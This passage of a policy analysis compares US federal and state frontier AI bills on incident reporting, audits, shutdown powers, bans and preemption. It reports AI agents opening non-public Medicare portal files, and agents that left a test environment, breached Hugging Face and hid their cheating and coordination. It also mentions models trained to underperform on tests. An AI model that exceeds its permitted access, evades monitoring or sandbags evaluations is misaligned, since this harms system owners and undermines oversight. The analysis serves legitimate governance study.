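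The federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, restricts false statements by developers less than SB 53 does. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The FRONTIER Act bans only statements in the transparency report that the developer knows are inaccurate.

### Which incidents developers must report, and when

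In the three state laws, a critical safety incident is any of four events:

1. Someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such behaviour do not count.

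The injury requirement excludes many incidents. If a foreign government stole the weights of America's most capable model, the developer would not have to report the theft under the first item until someone was injured. The FRONTIER Act removes this requirement from the first and third items, which is probably its most important improvement on the state laws.

But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and unclear terms can delay a reporting system for years. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives the example of the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after Congress passed it.

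The reporting deadlines also differ in length and starting point. SB 53 gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" an incident. New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act give it 72 hours from when it learns enough to reasonably believe one has occurred, so it can't extend the deadline by putting off a formal conclusion. All four require a report within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The June draft had kept California's 15 days, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

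Large developers must also send the government a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. This matters because a company may use a model for months before releasing it.

The public would see little of this information, and much less than officials would, although there are good security reasons for keeping some details secret. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and co-sponsor of the bill, cited a model that had broken out of its developer's testing environment as an incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But under the bill, the developer would report such an incident confidentially. The Under Secretary would give Congress and the president anonymised totals once a year, starting in January 2028.

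### A test case: the Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

SB 53 was the only one of these laws in force, and it probably did not require a report. Nobody stole model weights, and opening files on a health portal falls far short of the harm in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Even if OpenAI had lost control of the agent, no death or injury is known to have followed. The incident might have qualified if the agent had hidden its actions from OpenAI's monitoring and that deception had shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. The answer is the same under New York's and Illinois's definitions.

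The FRONTIER Act might have covered it, since loss of control is enough without an injury, but much would depend on what that undefined phrase means. An agent that ignores an order to stop is clearly out of control, but the case is harder if an agent goes too far in following a vague instruction and opens files that its developer never meant it to see. OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the company could have stopped the agent at any time and didn't know that it needed to. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act complain about models that hack other companies' systems, so they seem to have such events in mind, but they have not announced a definition.

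If the incident qualified, the reporting deadline would run from August, when OpenAI learned of it, not from June, when it happened. A 72-hour deadline would have passed by 3 September even if OpenAI had learned of the incident on 31 August. Under California's 15-day deadline, a report on 10 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

However, these reports would have gone to American officials. None of the reporting duties requires a developer to notify the owner of a system its model entered, although other laws, such as those on data breaches, may. Every reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that monitors its agents poorly gets more time than one that monitors them closely. Audits could reduce this problem by checking whether a developer can detect incidents.

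### Who checks the developer?

California and New York require developers to describe how they use outside assessors, but neither state makes them hire an auditor. Illinois was the first state to require an audit, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). From 2028, a large frontier developer there must hire a third party every year to check whether it has complied with the law, including the requirement to follow its own framework. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

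The FRONTIER Act adopts this audit for its second tier to establish whether a company is following its plan. For the third tier, it adds a more ambitious check, in which an independent verification organization would judge whether the plan and the company's safety measures are good enough.

To get a licence, a verifier would have to show the Under Secretary that it is independent of the AI industry and has an adequate plan for testing developers, keeping its methods up to date and prescribing corrections. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence if the verifier lost its independence, failed to follow its plan in a way that seriously impaired its work, or used obsolete methods. The verifier would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. This last ground would not apply if the verifier had identified the fault and recommended an adequate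 remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives verifiers a strong reason to put their criticisms in writing.

A model is "good enough" if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. One natural reading is that *B* must exceed *p* × *H*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* is the probability of a catastrophe and *H* is the harm it would do. Under that reading, a model with expected benefits of $100 billion would pass even with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion in harm, because the expected harm is only $50 billion. Many people would find that chance intolerable. The verifier would also have to estimate all three numbers, and has no established way to do so for a new model.

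After each assessment, which must take place at least every six months, the process would run as follows:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't suppress it.
2. The developer has 14 days to explain in writing how it will respond to any recommended corrections.
3. The verifier has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate.
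4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

The bill would fine developers that fail to hire a verifier, deny it access or mislead the government, but it would not directly fine them for rejecting a correction. The Under Secretary would write rules on when developers must make corrections. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could issue an emergency order.

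#### Choosing one's own examiner

Each developer would choose a licensed verifier and, presumably, pay it, so verifiers would have the same reason to be lenient as auditors under the September accord. With only about five companies in the top tier, losing one client could ruin a verifier. The bill bars result-based fees for the yearly audit but not for verifiers, whose conflicts of interest it leaves to the Under Secretary's rules.

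The bill has some protection against this. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent. These protections are much stronger than the accord's, but it would be simpler for the government to collect the fees and assign the examiners itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* would go further. It argues that the government should do the checking at first, because no private market for it exists yet, and hand the work to approved private firms only as a healthy market develops. This would avoid the conflict of interest but would need a government office with enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology raises the same staffing concern about a proposal for compulsory testing by CAISI.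 Under that proposal, developers could release a model if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would have little force if CAISI couldn't keep up.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar staffing problem. A developer would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one able to take on work, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the Under Secretary used the full 180 days allowed for writing the rules, the duty would begin at least a year and a half after enactment.

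#### Protection from lawsuits

The bill would also shield licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, except in cases of death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The plaintiff would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A hospital chain that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied, because the exception does not cover property.

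Verifiers probably need some protection from liability. A firm that earned a few million dollars for an assessment could never pay for a catastrophe, and few firms would enter the market if one mistake could bankrupt them. But the bill also sets no fine for a dishonest verifier, so the main sanction would be the loss of its licence. Capping a verifier's liability at some multiple of its fees would attract firms to the market while still exposing them to financial loss.

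Two California bills from 2025 address AI auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injury and property damage. This protection would have encouraged developers to seek certification voluntarily, but also to look for the easiest certifier. It would also have weakened the threat of lawsuits against the companies best placed to prevent harm, whereas the FRONTIER Act leaves that threat in place and protects only the verifiers. AB 1405, a more modest bill, would create a state register of AI auditors, with rules on conduct and a way for the public to report misconduct. The register would help people identify auditors, but it would not show that they are competent.

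### Who protects whistleblowers?

Employees may know about a danger long before an auditor does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who wins a retaliation case can recover legal fees.

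Illinois has similar protections, but its General Assembly defines a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who happened to notice a problem might not be covered. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the RAISE Act lacks whistleblower protection.

The FRONTIER Act also lacks a ban on retaliation by AI companies, although the June draft included one. Under the introduced bill, any member of the public could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, and presumably so could an employee. But if the company identified and dismissed that employee, the bill would provide no remedy. This omission is serious because the bill's deadlines depend on what a company knows, and employees are often the only people who can show when it knew.

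### What would a breach cost?

New York and Illinois can fine a large frontier developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. New York also requires smaller developers to report incidents, but its penalty provision for failing to report covers only large developers. The smaller developers' duty to report therefore doesn't meet the test of a binding rule.

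The June draft set a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day, and the FRONTIER Act keeps it. A violation lasting 30 days could be fined up to $30 million. That is 3% of annual revenue, or about 11 days' worth, for a company with revenue of $1 billion, and 0.06%, or a little over five hours' worth, for one with $50 billion.

The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the draft's penalties may be less strict than the states', whose laws do not clearly limit a continuing violation to $1 million a day. The comparison depends on how courts count violations. If a court treated a month's failure to publish a framework as a single first violation, a state could collect at most $1 million.

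A $30 million fine is enough to make even the richest developer publish a plan or report an incident, because complying costs far less. The fine is much less effective when complying means delaying a product. If a developer's framework required a 30-day delay for a model that would bring in $5 billion a year, waiting would cost about $410 million in revenue, nearly 14 times the fine. The FRONTIER Act also lets the federal attorney general, and state attorneys general who opt in, ask a court to order compliance. For the largest companies, that power would probably matter more than the fine.

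## Should government be able to stop, license or ban a model?

Officials may learn from an audit or an incident report that a model is dangerous, but that doesn't give them the power to stop it. Several proposals would provide that power, and they differ mainly in how early the government could act. The table lists them from the latest point, after someone has been harmed, to the earliest, before a company starts building the model.

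| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Standard of proof | Appeal | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, CLAIM Act | A hack by an AI agent | A court, in a lawsuit | That of a civil case | Through the courts | Damages |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Secretary of Homeland Security | None stated | Petition to the Secretary, then a federal appeals court | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
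| Anthropic's draft bill | Near-term risk of catastrophe from one of three causes | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Preliminary determination, then a written finding | Hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | $10 million a day; up to 10 years in prison |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Deployment of a model above 10^26 operations | Energy Department runs the evaluation | No pass mark | No verdict to appeal | At least $1 million a day |
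| Jayapal's charter framework | Operating an AI company, or releasing a high-risk system | Congress or a new authority | Company must show the system is safe | Not yet drafted | Amount not set |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Building superintelligence, or advanced AI during a pause | New Department of AI | Company needs approval | Not in the sponsors' summary | Up to 20 years in prison; dissolution |

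### Lawsuits after a hack

Two bills would leave the decision to courts. Senators Josh Hawley (R-Missouri) and Chris Murphy (D-Connecticut) proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, and Representative Lori Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act. According to Crowell & Moring, the bills would create new grounds for suing the developers and operators of AI agents over hacking incidents. A company in Hugging Face's position could then bring a claim written for its situation instead of relying on general negligence law.

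These bills don't require officials to predict which models will be dangerous, and they don't take harmless models off the market by mistake. But a lawsuit can't stop an attack in progress, and liability still has the same limits for the largest disasters.

### A shutdown order after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), H.R. 9917, would require companies to be able to cut off users and shut their systems down. It would also let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, once a "covered incident" has occurred. Four kinds of event qualify:

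- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- it does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only the second requires any harm, and its damage threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. In *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's office describes the power as covering systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has already happened.

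A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no expiry date for an order, so a shutdown could last until the Secretary or the court lifted it.

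A company with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in about $137 million a day, so a $20 million fine would equal about 15% of one day's revenue. The company might pay for a while to keep its main product running. The bill has no criminal penalty, though the Attorney General could ask a court to intervene.

A shutdown would also hurt businesses that depend on the model, a concern raised in TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026). The bill would partly address this by requiring the department, when writing the rules, to consider gentler steps such as slowing a system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version.

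### Would the kill switch have covered Hugging Face?

The bill appeared just after the breach became public, but Broadband Breakfast questions whether it would cover the breach. The breach began in an internal test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released, and either fact might put it outside the bill.

One dispute would be over the bill's exception for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the exception ended when an agent left that environment by breaking into another company. OpenAI could reply that the agents were still working on the test they had been given, and that "other structured testing" isn't limited to controlled environments. The Anthropic, Meta and Google breaches also began in tests, so the same dispute would arise over each of them.

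The stronger reason the bill might not cover an unreleased model is that it applies only to operators that make "such technology" available to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. An unreleased model has no customers or revenue. The Secretary might treat it as a new version of something OpenAI already sold, but the bill doesn't specify when two versions count as the same technology. On a literal reading, even a newly released model could fall outside the bill until it had a full year of sales.

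Without these two obstacles, the breach would probably qualify, because concealment counts even if nobody is hurt. The agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

A shutdown order would still have come late, because companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it, and the events that OpenAI asked outside researchers to review lasted a week. The order could have prevented a second attack, but it would have been very unlikely to prevent the first.

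The department could fix the revenue problem itself, because the bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and technology within 90 days. It has no such power over the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to fix the testing exception. Congress could make the exception end as soon as a system enters a computer whose owner has not agreed to take part in the test. Developers could then still provoke bad behaviour in the laboratory without triggering a shutdown.

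### Acting on a warning

Anthropic has shared a draft bill with members of Congress that would let the government halt a model before any harm occurs. According to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could act only on a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm above the usual threshold for a catastrophe. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would need to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

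Anthropic has an obvious interest in this design, since Commerce forced two of its models off the market in June without going to a judge. The design still has merit, because someone outside the administration would look at the evidence before customers lost the product. Judges can issue temporary orders within hours when they have to, so the safeguard need not cause much delay. But a judge would have to decide between government and company experts on a technical question that few judges understand.

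The FRONTIER Act leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce. Under the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, an emergency order need not suspend a model entirely and could instead restrict it to particular users or require particular safeguards. It would extend to modified versions and to new models trained substantially on the banned model's outputs, so a company couldn't escape by renaming a copy. The process would run as follows:

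1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order. The company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger is too imminent.
2. The company has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must share all the information behind the order and show that "adequate evidence" supports it.
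3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days, or seven days after the hearing decision if that is sooner, unless a final order replaces it.
4. A final order requires a written finding with reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it any number of times by making a new finding.

A model could therefore stay suspended for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify the order again. The Secretary may appoint the hearing officer, so the company would in effect be appealing to the person who suspended its model. A federal court in Washington could overturn a final order only if it was arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful.

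Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it. If the Secretary let the provisional order lapse, no court could ever rule on whether the evidence had justified it. The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority violates the Constitution. A company claiming that the Secretary had used a valid power to punish its political speech might not fit that exception, and so might be unable to challenge the order in court for up to 45 days.

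The trigger is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is itself only a foreseeable and material chance of disaster. Read literally, the definition covers a present chance of a disaster that could be years away. Anthropic's requirement of a near-term risk seems closer to what most people mean by an emergency.

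The Secretary wouldn't have to weigh the model's benefits either, and could lawfully suspend the model even if a licensed verifier had just concluded that its benefits outweighed its risks.

The FRONTIER Act, though, deals with the Hugging Face breach better than the Kill Switch Act does, because it covers development and internal use and its emergency power has no exception for testing. The breach was not a catastrophe, but the Secretary could have argued that the same agents might cause one if OpenAI kept running them.

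One clause of the bill would restrain the government more than current law does. It would make emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists this limit among the bill's main provisions. An action taken another way would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But officials could avoid the clause by citing a lesser danger, such as an ordinary export concern, which is roughly what Commerce relied on in June.

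The clause might also weaken the Kill Switch Act. The clause bars the use of any other law for this purpose unless that law expressly refers to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, and the Kill Switch Act doesn't. If Congress passed both as written, a developer served with a Homeland Security order could argue that only Commerce had the power to issue it.

### Evaluation, approval and charters

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, from Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying them. According to CongressDocket, a site that summarises bills, the incidents of concern include loss of control, weaponisation by adversaries, scheming by the model and threats to critical infrastructure.

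Deployment means giving anyone outside the company access, and the bill's text on Congress.wiki expressly includes open-source releases. The requirement does not apply to internal use. The fine is at least $1 million a day, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), whereas the other bills set only maximum fines.

The bill would only require developers to take part in the evaluation, so a model with alarming results could still go on sale. The evaluation would therefore mainly give the government information and some power to delay a model. The bill has been in a Senate committee since September 2025. A legislative package from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, contains a similar Energy Department programme, according to her office.

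Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, wants to require federal approval for both AI companies and their high-risk systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her National AI Charter Act, a framework she has not yet turned into a bill. An AI company worth $1 billion or more would need Congress's approval to operate, and a smaller one would need a charter from a new authority. Companies of either size would have to renew their permission every ten years. High-risk systems would have to prove safe in isolated government facilities and win federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

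Many of the charter's conditions have little to do with catastrophic risk. Companies couldn't own both AI systems and the infrastructure that runs them, and they would have to give a union representative a board seat. The framework doesn't define "AI company", so it isn't yet clear whether a hospital group that builds its own diagnostic software would need a charter.

Jayapal bases her proposal on the supervision of national banks, but a regulator, rather than Congress, charters those banks. If Congress voted on each large AI company's charter, a company's survival could depend on its popularity with the majority party or on how much it spent on lobbying. An expert authority could also refuse a charter for bad reasons, but a court could more easily make it explain its decision.

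Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, supports the framework by comparing AI companies with banks, drug makers and nuclear operators, which must all meet public terms before doing business. The comparison shows that prior approval is a normal part of American law, but it is less helpful for deciding whether an AI model is safe. A drug maker tests a fixed substance on patients with a particular illness and measures whether they recover. A general model has no single use, and its abilities change when users connect it to new tools. A trial of a few months also cannot measure a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe.

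The nuclear comparison works better in one respect. A reactor can be dangerous before it sells any electricity, and the breaches of 2026 also happened before release. A rule that controlled only model releases would not have covered them.

### The proposed ban

The Sanders–Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would act earliest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a pause covering systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). That threshold is a tenth of the usual one, so it would cover more companies than the state laws do. The pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of AI was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

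After the pause, anyone building or selling advanced AI would need a charter. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which means forced dissolution, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

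Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but it faces "long odds" in Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a co-sponsor, is planning a bill on recursive self-improvement that would go further in one respect, by imposing criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring.

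#### Could the definition apply to existing models?

The scope of the ban proposed by Sanders and Casar depends on which version of their definition applies. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary that accompanied their announcement on 3 September, covered systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, as well as systems that someone could easily modify to do so. When they unveiled the bill on 23 September, they described a system that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

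Leading models already match an average adult at translation, programming and many written examinations, arguably a broad range of tasks, so a prosecutor could have made a plausible case against them under the first version. Under the second, the prosecutor would have to show that a model was better than humans in most domains.

Even the narrower wording leaves open which humans a model must outperform. A model that beats the average adult in most domains might still do worse than specialists in nearly all of them. The sponsors also haven't listed the domains. Chemistry, law and wedding planning could each count as one, or a court could divide chemistry into twenty.

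The definition's second, independent test covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Nothing developers have disclosed suggests that a current model could do this. But nobody can test the whole ability directly, so officials would have to infer it from narrower ones, such as hacking and deception.

Those smaller abilities create the greatest uncertainty. Roll Call reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify their own functions and to help design weapons of mass destruction. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. According to Crowell & Moring, the definition of superintelligence itself includes the capacity to enter secured systems without authorisation. If deception or unauthorised access is enough, the ban covers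 existing models, because agents did both in the summer of 2026. If these are only warning signs, the ban probably doesn't cover today's models, although the pause would still stop work on their successors.

A law that can send an engineer to prison for 20 years shouldn't leave this much doubt about which systems count as superintelligent. Courts can strike down a criminal law that doesn't give people fair notice of what it forbids. Congress could reduce the problem by having the new department publish tests and formally classify systems. Continuing to run a system would then be a crime only after the department had classified it as superintelligent. Developers might still train a model to do badly on the tests, or stop just below the threshold.

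### Approval or intervention?

The choice between prior approval and an emergency power depends partly on how often each leads to mistakes. Suppose companies release 20 frontier models in a year and one of them is dangerous. A three-month review of every model would delay the 19 harmless ones by a total of 57 months. An emergency power that wrongly suspended two harmless models for 45 days each would delay them by a total of three months. The emergency power does far less harm, provided somebody notices the dangerous model in time.

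A model that keeps breaking into the wrong computers may leave traces long before it causes a disaster. Other dangers may come without warning, as when a user quietly obtains instructions for making a pathogen and the first sign is an outbreak. A review could catch the model's ability to provide such instructions beforehand, if the examiners knew what to ask. In the example, looking for dangers that come without warning adds 54 months of delay, all of which is wasted if the review misses them.

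Either system needs officials who understand the models. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bill does little to set up the office that would carry it out. The Secretary would have to consult the head of that office about an emergency order but could ignore the advice.

The bill also gives the Secretary an odd incentive not to publish methods for technical assessments, because a final order needs an assessment only if Commerce has published relevant methods.

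Prior approval would require much more expertise, because officials would have to examine every model, not only suspicious ones. The Trump administration prefers to leave AI to existing regulators. Forkast, a trade publication, reports that at a September meeting co-hosted by the administration, the G20 countries endorsed principles that advise against new regulators for AI. But a bank or medicines regulator has little reason to know whether a general-purpose model can attack a power grid.

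Approval also makes political misuse easier to hide. An official who suspends a model has to sign an order and give reasons, but one who wants to block a model awaiting approval can just delay the decision. The company then loses money every day and has nothing to challenge in court. The Sanders–Casar pause is even more open to this misuse because it would last until the new department was fully staffed. A president who disliked the industry could prolong it by leaving posts empty, while one who wanted to "encourage" superintelligence, as Trump told the United Nations he does, could fill them with people who would approve everything. A deadline for each decision would limit both kinds of abuse. Models could be approved automatically if officials missed the deadline, but the safety check would then depend on having enough staff.

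The case for approval is strongest when a company plans to publish a model's weights. An order can take a hosted model offline quickly, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act's orders would bind the developer and people knowingly acting with it, not others who already have the weights. The Kill Switch Act covers models offered through an interface, a hosted service or a similar mechanism, so a downloadable model may fall outside it. Congress could require approval only for releases of weights and rely on emergency orders, with early access to a judge, for models that their developers can still switch off.

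## Should federal law replace state law on frontier AI?

If Congress regulates frontier developers, it also has to decide what happens to the state laws that already do. Developers could end up with fewer duties than they have now if a weak federal law displaced California's SB 53. But if Congress passed a strong law and kept every state law in place, a developer could have to report the same incident to several governments, on different forms and by different dates.

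### How federal law displaces state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme, so when a federal rule and a state rule actually conflict, a judge must apply the federal one. Federal law includes statutes and the regulations agencies write under powers Congress has given them.

In express preemption, Congress says in a statute that it overrides state law, and lawyers argue about what the wording covers. Conflict preemption applies when Congress hasn't said whether federal law overrides state law, but a company can't obey both, or the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. If a federal law ordered developers to keep a model's security flaws secret and a state law ordered them to publish those flaws, no developer could obey both, so the state law would give way. Courts occasionally also find field preemption, where Congress has taken over a whole area of regulation, such as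 nuclear safety. Conflict and field preemption are both weak arguments against state frontier AI laws today, because there is no federal frontier AI statute.

The Constitution also limits state laws where Congress has not acted. It gives Congress power over commerce between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses. Courts may also strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits, but they seldom do. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from the offspring of tightly confined sows, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. SB 53 looks easier to defend than the pork ban because it treats developers alike wherever they are based, several of the largest are in California, and a safety plan costs them little.

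An executive order can't void a state statute because it is an instruction to federal officials, and no act of Congress lets the president cancel state AI laws. The president can have the attorney general sue a state, but a judge decides whether to strike down the state's law. Within days of Trump's December 2025 order, Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, wrote that the president lacks the authority "to ban state AI regulation", according to Broadband Breakfast.

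### The executive order, the framework and the FTC

Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), accepts much of this. It calls for Congress to pass a national standard and describes its other measures as steps to take until one exists.

Its litigation task force can argue that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, including any that make models alter truthful outputs or that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

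The First Amendment argument is the most relevant to frontier AI laws, which mostly require developers to disclose information. It has some precedent, since in 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they moderate content. But the First Amendment binds Congress as well as the states, so a ruling that struck down SB 53's disclosure duties on this ground would cast doubt on the similar duties in the FRONTIER Act.

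Trump's order also puts financial pressure on states. A state on Commerce's list loses its share of the money left in a $42.5 billion broadband programme after the networks are paid for. Agencies must also consider withholding discretionary grants unless a state promises not to enforce the offending law while it receives the money. A state that refuses keeps its law but forgoes the funds. However, Congress controls federal spending, so a state could challenge a condition that Congress never authorised. The order's broadband condition also applies only as far as federal law allows.

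The order also directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to start considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. Unlike an executive order, a valid FCC regulation would count as federal law and so could preempt state laws. But Congress gave the FCC authority over communications by wire and radio, and it is hard to see how that covers a company's plan for managing a dangerous model.

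The framework that the White House sent Congress on 20 March 2026 is a proposal and does not displace any state law until Congress acts on it. The White House said the framework "can succeed only if it is applied uniformly across the United States", according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026). Six Democratic senators responded within days with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would cancel the December order, though Trump could veto that bill too.

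The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has argued for conflict preemption based on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. It says that if a state made a developer change a model's truthful answers, the developer would have to deceive its customers to comply. Trump's order gave the FTC until 11 March to issue a statement on this. On 1 July the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a draft. Under the draft, Colorado's AI Act and similar laws are "impliedly preempted" wherever they conflict with federal regulation. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

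A policy statement explains how an agency reads the law, and judges can disagree with it. Even a judge who agreed with this one would have little reason to apply it to frontier safety laws. SB 53 makes developers publish plans and report incidents, and neither duty requires them to change a model's answers.

### Why Colorado produced no ruling

The December order named Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt mainly with algorithmic discrimination, as an example of excessive state regulation. Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, and the Justice Department joined the suit, according to Clubic's *L'IA provoque un bras de fer inédit entre Washington et les États* (2026).

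Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled and about seven weeks before the original was due to take effect. EPIC complained that the new law drops "many important safety and testing requirements". Courts normally treat a challenge to a repealed law as moot, so the court is unlikely to rule on the Justice Department's arguments in this case. On 29 November, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the task force or the FTC's theory would lead to a court ruling before Congress writes a statute.

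The pressure may still have worked, since a state that faces a federal lawsuit and the loss of broadband money has reasons to retreat before a judge rules. But legislators had already postponed the Colorado law in 2025, before Trump signed his order, and local businesses had opposed it from the start, so the suit may have hastened a change that was coming anyway.

WLF (2026), a commentary from the free-market Washington Legal Foundation, concluded in June that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of government involved. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had just published such a compromise.

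### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*. Trahan's office said the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on watermarks. The frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a term the draft did not distinguish from preemption. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, said the draft would turn the existing floor "into a federal ceiling".

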